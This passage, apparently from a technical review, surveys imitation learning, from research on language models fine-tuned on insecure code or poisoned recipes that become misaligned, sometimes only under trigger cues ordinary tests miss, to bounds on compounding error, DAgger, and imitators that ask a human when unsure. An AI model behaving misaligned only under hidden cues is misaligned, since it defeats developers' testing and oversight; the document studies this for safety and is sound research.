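The teaching comparison is also less reassuring than it first seemed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1, then added cues from the training requests to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With these cues, the model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. Stating an innocent purpose during training had kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversations but hadn't prevented the model from learning it.

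### How many bad examples it takes

Real demonstrations are mostly good, so the effect matters more if a few bad examples can cause it. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 and found that the share of incorrect answers needed to cause the effect varied widely by subject. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures. Their graphs show little moral misalignment until most of the data are wrong, yet in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%. Because of this contradiction, their results deserve little weight.

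Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested each model on the usual questions, both alone and with an instruction to format the answers as text in the programming language Python. The instruction made the questions resemble the training examples.

| Experiment with GPT-4o | Bad examples | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
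| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Ordinary | Misalignment at 25% bad examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | Mild misalignment at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health and legal answers | Ordinary | Noticeable only above 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned, even at 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Python format | 22.3% of answers misaligned at 20% |

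With the Python format, models showed some misalignment even when only 5% of their training examples contained insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, and the rest of which were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

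Good examples can therefore hide the effect without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return a misaligned model almost to normal on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues gave models as many as 10,000 examples of helpful conversation after the insecure code, but the models could still give misaligned answers when a question contained cues related to code. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could easily miss this.

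Language models wrote all these bad examples, usually under instructions to be wrong. The evidence on natural mistakes is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code that people had written for real projects and on people's wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. Among the models that remained coherent enough to include, misalignment was below 1% for every set of human data. It was only slightly higher with the flawed sets than with the good ones, and not consistently so, and the toxic persona was barely active.

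This is the closest available test of whether ordinary human error spreads, and it suggests that such error usually doesn't. But it is one group's work on a few datasets, and the researchers say it doesn't rule out the effect for human data with more obvious malice. The starting model also matters. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and fine-tuning it on harmless human data raised that rate.

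### What decides the outcome

The main question about the courier's mistakes is whether other couriers make the same ones. Suppose half of each courier's mistakes come from misreading labels, which happens independently between couriers, and half come from a faulty map they all use. A vote among three couriers then reduces the error rate only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. Recording 1,000 couriers wouldn't lower it further, because they would all use the same map. Adding couriers from a company with a different map could help more than adding many from the same company.

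Mistakes that come from a shared habit are harder to correct than those that come from a shared map. If most couriers roll through a particular stop sign when the street looks empty, the imitator won't stop there reliably at any temperature, and at a low temperature it will roll through every time. Someone has to recognise the habit as a mistake and either correct the recordings or tell the system that it is a mistake.

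A mistake can look intended whether or not other people make it too. A misread label looks like an accident, and the courier's other deliveries support that interpretation. But suppose one courier throws every parcel over the fence because the depot has set an impossible quota. The recordings show the throwing but not the quota, so the courier appears not to care about the customers. If the imitator is a language model that also answers customers' complaints, its replies might show the same indifference.

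The depot could attach the reason to each recording, as the teaching requests did for the insecure code. But GPT-4.1's bad behaviour returned when a question resembled those requests, so an explanation may only limit the problem to days when somebody mentions the quota. Leaving out that courier's recordings would be safer, even if they are only 5% of the total.

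## How the learner's own errors add up over time

Removing mistakes from the recordings doesn't prevent the imitator from making its own. Suppose the courier never takes a wrong turn, and the imitator copies the courier well but misses one turn. It is now on a street where the courier never drives, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. This makes another error more likely, which may take the imitator even further from the route. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It doesn't arise when a program sorts photographs, because a wrong answer about one photograph doesn't change the next.

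*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the effect in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a track that floats in space, and a program learned to copy the steering from the image on the screen. Adding more laps of human driving didn't reduce the program's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't help it learn to recover from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the recordings had no examples of getting free.

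### What one wrong turn can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this damage. Let e be the imitator's error rate, meaning the probability that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the T decisions that the demonstrator faces in a run. Assume that each decision costs between 0 and 1 and, for simplicity, that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. The limit then follows in three steps:

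1. The error probabilities at the T decisions add up to Te, so the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once is at most Te.
2. If it never departs, its day goes exactly as the demonstrator's would have gone, at the same cost.
3. If it does depart, the rest of the day could go arbitrarily badly. But there are only T decisions and each costs at most 1, so the extra cost is at most T.

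The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T = T²e. The same argument works for a demonstrator who sometimes makes random mistakes, if e is the average total variation distance between the learner's and demonstrator's policies at each decision.

For a courier imitator with an error rate of 0.001, the chance of departing from the human at least once a day is at most 10%, and the extra cost is at most 10 units a day. If each error added one unit of cost and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units a day.

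Some environments reach the limit. Suppose the depot has two exits, one leading to the courier's route and the other to a motorway with no way back that day. Taking the wrong exit costs 1 unit for that decision and 1 for every later one. The courier never takes the wrong exit. The imitator takes it with probability 0.1 but copies the courier perfectly everywhere else. Its error rate, averaged over the courier's 100 decisions, is 0.1/100 = 0.001, and its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

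That example puts all the error into the first decision. If the error rate is 0.001 at every decision, later errors affect less of the day, and the limit falls to about 5 units. Lecture notes from the course *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) describe a game that comes close to this limit. In each round the player presses 0 or 1. The right button in the first round is the one shown in a picture. After that, it is the one shown if the previous right answer was 0, and the other one if it was 1. If an imitator applies this rule to its own previous answer, one mistake makes it keep pressing the wrong button until it makes another. If it misapplies the rule with probability e each time, it is wrong in round t with probability (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵗ)/2. Over 100 rounds with e = 0.001, it gives 4.7 wrong answers on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over.

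### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect examples from the situations the imitator gets itself into. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), would work like this for the courier:

1. Record the courier at work and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator do the round, and record the situations it reaches.
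3. Ask the courier what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the imitator that does best in a separate test.

The courier can also make some of the decisions during the early rounds. This often helps because an early imitator makes many errors and reaches situations that a later one never would.

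To see why this helps, imagine that the imitator makes the first t decisions of the day and the courier makes the rest. When t is 0, this is an ordinary day for the courier, and when t is 100, the imitator does everything. Increasing t by 1 hands over a single decision. If the imitator and the courier agree on it, nothing changes. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the courier handles everything afterwards. Adding up all T handovers gives a limit of

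u × T × e,

where e is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches.

If the courier can always get back to the route by the next decision, a wrong turn adds at most 1 unit of loss. With u = 1 and e = 0.001, the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units a day, compared with 10 for plain cloning. But correction doesn't help much if a mistake can't be undone. Once the van is on the motorway, even the courier can't get back that day, so u is 100 and the limit is 10 again.

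The comparison between 10 and 0.1 makes DAgger look better than it should, because e stands for two different error rates. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 decisions is harder to achieve in the imitator's own situations, which include those its errors lead to. A policy that steers well on the usual route may be too simple to handle the unusual streets too. The full theorem also includes a term for the rounds before the imitator has learned enough, and this term shrinks with further rounds of training.

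DAgger greatly improved performance in the games. Each round of training on Super Tux Kart added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the DAgger program almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. A program trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies from different rounds at random, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the DAgger imitators eventually learned to get free of obstacles because their training data came to include situations where Mario was stuck.

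DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can say what they would do without being in control. The imitator also has to make mistakes during training, which is acceptable in a video game but not with a real van near pedestrians. Another problem is that DAgger treats all disagreements between the imitator and the demonstrator as equally serious. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the demonstrator just chooses to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only counts disagreements could therefore prefer to drive off the cliff immediately. One way to avoid this is to ask the demonstrator how bad the consequences of each action would be, as well as which action is right.

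### When a longer day makes no difference

For years, these results suggested that cloning was inherently worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the difference comes from how the imitator learns from recorded demonstrations. The older analysis counts mismatched actions, while Foster and colleagues study *log loss*, which behavioural cloning normally minimises.

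Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so minimising log loss over a day finds the policy that makes the whole day's record most probable. The chances of rain or traffic affect every candidate policy equally, so they don't change the comparison. Minimising log loss therefore fits the policy to complete days, even though the program computes the loss one decision at a time.

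Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the *Hellinger distance*. Its square is

D_H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible days x, and P and Q are their probabilities under the demonstrator and the imitator. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same day. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays small when the imitator misses something that the demonstrator does very rarely.

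Suppose training chooses among K candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, using n recorded days. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_H² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/n.

The horizon T doesn't appear. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, it is easy to see what this means for harm. Any day on which the imitator departs from such a demonstrator has P(x) = 0, so it contributes its full probability, Q(x), to the sum. The chance of departing at any point in the day is therefore at most D_H². If the total reward for a day can vary by at most R, a small chance of departing can cause only a small loss. Allowing for a larger constant in their proof, Foster and colleagues obtain

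extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2K/δ)/n.

Suppose there are a million candidates, 10,000 recorded days and a 1 in 100 chance that the guarantee fails. If the courier can lose up to 1 unit on each of the day's 100 decisions, R is 100 and the limit is about 1.5 units a day. With 200 decisions, R and the limit would both double, whereas T²e would quadruple. If the whole day is instead scored 0 or 1, depending only on whether all the parcels arrive by evening, R is 1 and the limit is about 0.015 however many decisions the day contains.

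This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because an imitator that takes the wrong exit with probability 0.1 still loses 10 units a day. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, log loss makes such an imitator unlikely once there are enough recordings.

The result depends on K staying manageable as the day gets longer, which is reasonable if the imitator uses one rule for all its decisions. If it learns a separate rule for each decision, the number of candidates multiplies with every extra decision, so ln K grows in proportion to T and the limit grows with T² again. DAgger can help in that case. When one rule serves for every decision, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on log-loss cloning by more than a constant factor for every set of candidates, even if the method can question the demonstrator and mistakes are recoverable.

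Interaction can still help with particular tasks. Suppose the courier loads the van in an elaborate order that varies from day to day, and any order works as long as the courier then checks the labels. An imitator trained by cloning has to learn the elaborate loading, while one trained with DAgger can load the van badly and learn only the label check that corrects the loading. Foster and colleagues prove that this kind of advantage can be arbitrarily large, though they call their example somewhat contrived.

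The real courier also slips at random, and random demonstrators are harder to copy. One unexpected action no longer rules out a candidate policy, so the learner has to estimate probabilities. Leaving out constant factors, the limit becomes

σ√(ln(K/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(K/δ)/n,

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices make the total reward vary. The courier's ordinary mistakes are rare and cost 1 unit each, so σ is about 1. The first term is then only 0.04 units a day and the second about 1.7. For a demonstrator whose random choices could make the whole day perfect or hopeless, σ could be as high as 50, which would raise the first term to about 2.1. That term is also slow to shrink, since halving it takes four times as many recordings.

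Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on the behaviour of other neural networks. They used a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that a longer run didn't have a larger total. The imitators' losses didn't grow significantly with the horizon in either task. The losses did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings of brackets needed a more complicated policy, which was harder to learn. In all the tests the imitator had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy.

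### Small errors in steering

The results so far depend on the imitator being able to choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator. That makes sense for "left" or "right", but not for a steering angle. If the courier steers 12 degrees and the imitator 12.001, that counts as a disagreement, and they will probably disagree like this at every decision. As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, an imitator can come very close to every recorded action without ever matching one exactly. In that case e = 1, and the limit T²e is useless.

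In a *stable* system, small differences shrink over time. If something nudges the van sideways, for example, the effect fades within a few moments. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation may still be unsafe in such a system. They construct a family of tasks in which the world is stable, both on its own and with the demonstrator in control, but the imitator's error can still grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per decision. At that rate, the error grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 decisions and 17,000 over 200, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the imitator's policy can change between similar situations.

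A simplified version of their argument uses two vans. Let x be a van's distance from the middle of the lane. Without steering, one van multiplies x by 1.05 at each step, and the other multiplies it by −1.05, swinging to the opposite side. The courier always drives exactly in the middle, so the recordings from the two vans look the same. An imitator whose steering adds kx multiplies the distance by 1.05 + k in the first van and by −1.05 + k in the second. Setting k to −1.05 returns the first van to the middle in one step but multiplies the second van's distance by −2.1. No value of k makes both distances grow by less than 5% per step.

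The vans in this example are unstable without steering. The main theorem is more surprising because its system would stay stable if the imitator did nothing. But doing nothing wouldn't match the demonstrator's recorded actions. An imitator that matches those actions closely also responds in nearby situations that the recordings don't cover, and the response that stabilises the system in one possible world destabilises it in another.

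The theorem applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy responds smoothly to the current situation, has no memory, and adds the same kind of random noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the world can be unstable without the demonstrator's control, then in some tasks with enough dimensions the error can double at every decision, whatever kind of policy the imitator uses. An error of 0.001 could then reach a ceiling of 1 in about ten decisions.

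In a test of cloning on a difficult stable system, the imitator's error during execution rose as training went on, even though it was getting better at predicting the demonstrator's actions. Choosing actions at random worked better in the long run than any of the learned policies, because the stable system damped the random nudges. A developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have chosen the wrong policy.

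The remedies they find change either the data or the form of the policy:

- **More varied recordings.** If the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, for example because of small random disturbances, the imitator can learn how the demonstrator corrects them. Ordinary cloning then avoids exponential growth, provided that the demonstrator's control is stabilising and both policies are smooth.
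- **Action chunking.** The imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. In a stable system, small errors fade during each chunk. Chunks of 4 or 8 actions worked better than single actions in the experiments.
- **More complex randomness.** A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, can vary its randomness with the situation. It did better than ordinary cloning.
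- **Knowledge of the system.** If developers know how the van responds to steering, they can consider only policies that keep it stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on the first two of these. The negative theorems don't cover DAgger, because it involves querying the demonstrator again. The theorems also describe the worst tasks rather than typical ones. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, yet its imitators' losses hardly changed with the horizon.

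### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Foster and colleagues' main result assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, but often they don't. The courier may listen for children behind a parked car while the imitator has only a camera, or the imitator may be too small a network to represent everything the courier knows. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that a better algorithm or more computation can't remove the resulting error, and that much of the earlier work assumed there was none.

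A good method would at least find a policy nearly as close to the demonstrator as the best candidate is. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that log loss can fail to do this even with unlimited recordings, finding a policy whose squared Hellinger distance is about T times that of the best candidate. Suppose the best candidate's squared distance from the courier is 0.0001 over a day. The total variation distance is then at most 0.01, which limits the extra cost to 1 unit a day. If log loss finds a policy with a squared distance 100 times as large, the limit rises to 10 units.

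In some cases log loss does much worse. If a candidate gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does even once, its loss is infinite, however good it is otherwise. Training will therefore reject a nearly perfect courier that gives zero probability to a single turn the demonstrator took, and may choose a candidate that is mediocre everywhere.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that another method, which compares candidates on whole days and limits how much any one day can count, comes within a constant factor of the best candidate at any horizon. The recordings therefore contain enough information, but the computation is impractical for large sets of candidates. They prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each decision can avoid the factor of T in general. In their example, however, the best candidate's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ, which for the courier is less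 than 10⁻³⁰, and multiplying such a tiny error by 100 would do no noticeable harm. The weakness of log loss doesn't depend on such tiny numbers, and that weakness matters for language models, which learn by log loss and produce long texts one word at a time.

The effect of the horizon depends partly on how the best candidate's error is measured. Foster and colleagues show that a factor of T remains if the measure is the average rate of mismatched actions, but disappears under the chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that is infinite if the candidate never does something the demonstrator sometimes does. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) analyses imitators that can stop partway through a task. It measures the best candidate by its chance of departing from the demonstrator at least once during a run, and reports that the guarantee weakens gradually as this chance rises. But this chance can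 be T times the error rate per decision, so the guarantee can still be weak for long tasks.

### Comparing the bounds

In this table, each decision costs at most 1 unit, K is a million, n is 10,000 days and δ is 0.01. The first three rows give upper limits on the extra cost. The other rows show how large the error can become in the worst tasks.

| Method | Main assumptions | Effect of the horizon | Courier with T = 100 |
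|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Error rate e in the demonstrator's situations | T²e | 10 units a day |
| DAgger | Error rate e in the imitator's own situations; one wrong action adds at most u | uTe, plus a term that shrinks with training | 0.1 units if u = 1; 10 if u = 100 |
| Log-loss cloning | Candidates include a demonstrator who never acts at random; one rule for all decisions | 8T ln(2K/δ)/n | 1.5 units a day |
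| Log-loss cloning | Candidates don't include the demonstrator | Squared distance can be about T times the best candidate's | Limit of 10 units instead of 1, if the best squared distance is 0.0001 |
| Any method using only recordings | Continuous actions, stable world, simple policy | Error can grow as 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling | 130 times the initial error |
| Any method using only recordings | Continuous actions, world unstable without control | Error can grow as 2ᵀ, up to a ceiling | Ceiling within about ten decisions if the error starts at 0.001 |

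All these results apply to tasks that end and start again, like the courier's day, rather than to a world that never resets. The upper limits also depend on the most harm that one decision can do. If one decision can cause a disaster of 1,000,000 units, each of the first three limits becomes a million times larger. Even DAgger's limit rises from 0.1 to 100,000 units a day, while the human courier's disasters average 1 unit a day. The courier would have to record about 15 billion days of work to bring the log-loss limit down to 1 unit.

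## Bounding rare disasters by asking the human when unsure

The limits for cloning, DAgger and log loss assume that the task can be restarted. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues point out that all earlier formal work on imitation made this assumption. It suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not one with only one car. Simulated practice can help if the simulation is accurate enough. But nobody can restart a sales representative's relationship with a client, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a simulation could anticipate everything clients need.

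Irreversible mistakes also defeat learning by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). A learner with no other information can only find out which is which by taking one, and it can't undo the choice. Some earlier guarantees avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with what is still achievable after its mistakes, so a learner in Hell counts as performing optimally because every action there is equally bad.

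A person who already knows which action is safe can solve the problem if the learner asks in time. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks in time while it learns and acts, without restarts.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy that the courier might be following, and each has a *prior weight*, which is the probability that the imitator gives it before seeing any evidence. At every decision, the imitator does the following:

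1. It updates the weights. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the human's past actions, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the *posterior*. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It selects the leading models. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more models.
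3. It finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives to each action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. It asks the human to decide with whatever probability is left over, here called θ.

If the true model of the courier is among the leading models, the lowest probability they give an action can't be higher than the courier's own, so the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the courier is to take it. When the leading models disagree, the lowest probabilities for all the actions add up to much less than 1, so the imitator often asks.

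### Two possible couriers

Suppose nobody answers the door, and the courier can leave the parcel with a neighbour or on the step. The imitator has two models, and model A is the true one.

| | Neighbour | Step | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (true) | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator's own choice | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Final result, including the human's answers | 87% | 13% | |

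The human decides 30% of the time and chooses the step in a tenth of those cases, which adds 3 percentage points to the imitator's own 10%. The parcel therefore ends up on the step 1.3 times as often as with the courier alone. In general, this factor is at most 1 + θ for a single decision as long as the true model is in the leading set, which is the kind of ratio bound needed for rare disasters.

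Suppose the two models start with equal weights and α is 0.05. Each answer of "neighbour" from the human multiplies the odds on model A by 1.5, and each answer of "step" divides them by 4. Eight answers of "neighbour" in a row would eliminate model B. With the courier's usual mixture of answers, eliminating it takes about 14 answers on average. Once only model A is left, the imitator stops asking.

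The imitator could also eliminate the correct model, A. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the courier's first three answers are all "step". Model A's weight would then fall to 1.5%, too low for the leading set. From then on, the imitator would follow model B and leave 40% of these parcels on the step. It would no longer ask the courier, so it would never discover the error. A smaller α makes this less likely but requires more answers before the imitator can work alone.

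### The five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and k the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues state most of their results using the quantity

s = k(24/w + 12)/α³.

1. Theorem 1 limits the requests for help. If we add up θ³ over all future decisions, the expected total is at most s. The imitator may never stop asking completely, but it asks about a shrinking share of decisions. The expected number of requests in the first t decisions is at most (t²s)^(1/3).
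2. Theorem 2 says that the true model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof follows the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and on average never rises. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. In the example, this is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.
3. Theorem 3 says that if the true model stays in the set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
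4. Theorem 4 limits the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over t decisions. It grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per decision falls towards 0.
5. Theorem 5 limits the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator made every decision.

Theorems 4 and 5 also require the world to be *fair*, meaning that the consequences of an action don't depend on whether the human or the imitator chose it. The human's policy mustn't depend on this either.

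For Theorem 5, let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t decisions if the human makes all of them. Let q be the probability that it happens with the imitator at work and the true model in the leading set throughout. Then

q ≤ t²s / [ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3))]³, where z = t²s/(27p).

To limit the event's total probability, we have to add α/w for the possibility that the true model drops out.

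The proof multiplies together a factor of 1 + θ for each of the t decisions. The product would be small if θ were always small, but Theorem 1 limits θ only on average. A bad event may happen on exactly the days when the imitator asks unusually often, such as during a flood, and the rarer the event, the more unusual those days could be. This is why the bound shrinks so slowly as p falls, roughly in proportion to 1/(ln(1/p))³ once p is extremely small.

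Unlike the bounds for cloning and DAgger, this one doesn't require a limit on how bad an outcome can be. As long as the true model stays in the leading set, the imitator won't cause any event that the human would never cause. Cohen and colleagues argue that an increase in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%, because people take care to keep the most devastating events very rare.

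### What the bound is worth for the courier

In the example with two models, s is 960,000. Over a day of 100 decisions, the formula gives a number below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁹²³. Even for a single decision, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³. The courier's chance of a disaster is one in a million, so the theorem provides no information about it.

Changing α doesn't solve this. Dividing it by 10 makes the true model ten times less likely to drop out, according to Theorem 2, but multiplies s by 1,000. Since α must be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

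The factor 1 + θ gives a more useful bound if the designers also limit the imitator's total uncertainty over a day. Suppose the imitator adds up θ across its decisions and hands control to the human for the rest of the day before the total exceeds 1. The factors then multiply to at most e, or about 2.7. As long as the true model stays in the leading set, the chance of a disaster is at most about 2.7 in a million per day.

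The designers also have to keep α/w small. In the example, reducing it to one in a million over the imitator's whole working life requires an α of 0.0000005. The imitator then needs roughly 65 answers to eliminate model B, instead of 14. It would also do very little at first, because with θ at 0.3 it would hand the rest of the day over to the human after three decisions. This rule isn't one of the five theorems, but it follows from the same reasoning and depends on the same assumptions.

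### An experiment with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. The imitator has to learn these twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models.

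A client leaves for good once the recommendations are over 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, a model stayed in the leading set until the evidence against it was about 100 trillion to one. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one set of choices for the second client. The imitator therefore made those choices by itself with the lowest of these probabilities, 11%.

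Over 20 runs with different random seeds, no client left, and the imitator asked for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, or in about 1.5% of the steps. Clients asked for a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of its real decisions.

This is much better than the theorems guarantee. Theorem 1 would allow about 6 × 10¹⁹ requests in the same 32,768 steps, and Theorem 5 is just as uninformative. Only Theorem 2 gives a useful bound. It limits the chance of ever losing the true model to at most about 5 in a billion if all the models start with equal weights. The experiment is too small to measure rare failures, since 20 runs without losing a client are compatible with a loss in about 1 run in 7. It also satisfied the assumptions by design, because the true demonstrator was on the list and always available.

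### When the assumptions fail

In practice, the list of models probably won't include an exact model of the courier. Cohen and colleagues accept that there will always be some mismatch between a computer model and a person. The imitator asks when its leading models disagree, but they can all be wrong in the same way. For example, if every model relies on a camera alone, they may all predict normal speed where the courier would hear children and slow down, and the imitator won't ask. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best model on the list rarely caused the bad event, but they haven't proved it.

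A longer list is more likely to include the true courier but leaves less prior weight for each model. One very general list contains every program that can compute a policy reasonably quickly, with the weight halved for each extra bit of program length. If the courier's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, w is about 10⁻³⁰¹ and 1/w⁴ is about 10¹²⁰⁴. The designers also need to set α below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating w.

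Recording the human before the imitator starts work can quickly raise the true model's weight if the other models make different predictions. It helps much less against models that differ from the courier only in emergencies, including a model of someone hostile who behaves normally until then. Ordinary recordings contain almost no evidence against such models, so the imitator has to keep them in the leading set and ask the human when an emergency comes.

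A human may not be able to answer in time. If a child runs into the road, the van can't wait for a phone call. The imitator is most likely to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, where a delay may be especially dangerous. The human may also become less reliable. A courier who answers two questions a week from an office may not know the traffic and the weather as well as one who drives all day. If the courier's answers get worse because the imitator has been making most of the decisions, the fairness condition fails and Theorems 4 and 5 no longer apply.

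Computation is another obstacle, because the imitator has to keep track of an enormous number of models. Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the trusted policy for restraining an optimiser in their later paper, but they say that nobody yet knows how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation. One possibility is to train an *ensemble*, a group of separate networks, and have the imitator ask for help when their predictions differ. In experiments, this has made imitators more robust, although only in environments that restart. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Several networks trained on the same dry-weather recordings could all be confidently wrong about a flood.

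### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure how similar situations are instead of using the posterior. They assume that an action the human recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the situations. The learner can then take an action by itself if the human has recommended it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks.

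This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any learner whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the human could always avoid one. The learner also needs to know that the human's policy belongs to a class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Then both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need help fall towards 0 as the number of decisions grows. The 2025 paper also shows that such a learner can earn nearly as much reward as the human, in a world that never restarts and may never repeat a situation.

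The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes m numbers to describe a situation, the limits Plaut and colleagues prove on the extra risk and the share of requests both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2m+2)), where T is now the total number of decisions. For a courier's career of a million decisions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this is about 3% if m is 1, 53% if m is 10, and 93% if m is 100. A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, so the method would need a much shorter description of each situation that still includes everything relevant to safety. The learner has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues admit is far from trivial, but it doesn't have to construct that description explicitly.

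### Declining when models disagree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that compares existing AI models instead of asking a human. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe (s is now a number of models), but doesn't require knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it declines to answer.

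With the two courier models, s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm again leaves the parcel with a neighbour 60% of the time, leaves it on the step 10% of the time, and declines the other 30% of the time. For any set of harmful outputs, Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is a true ratio bound, but it covers one request at a time and is useful only if the s safest models are very safe.

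The main difficulty is that even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer. Suppose we average the s lowest probabilities for each answer, and these averages add up to only 1 in 10,000 across all answers. The algorithm with R = 10 will then decline 99.9% of the time. Raising R makes it answer more often but weakens the guarantee. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as not robust or practical enough for deployment and proposes a variant that uses failed attempts to identify unsafe models.

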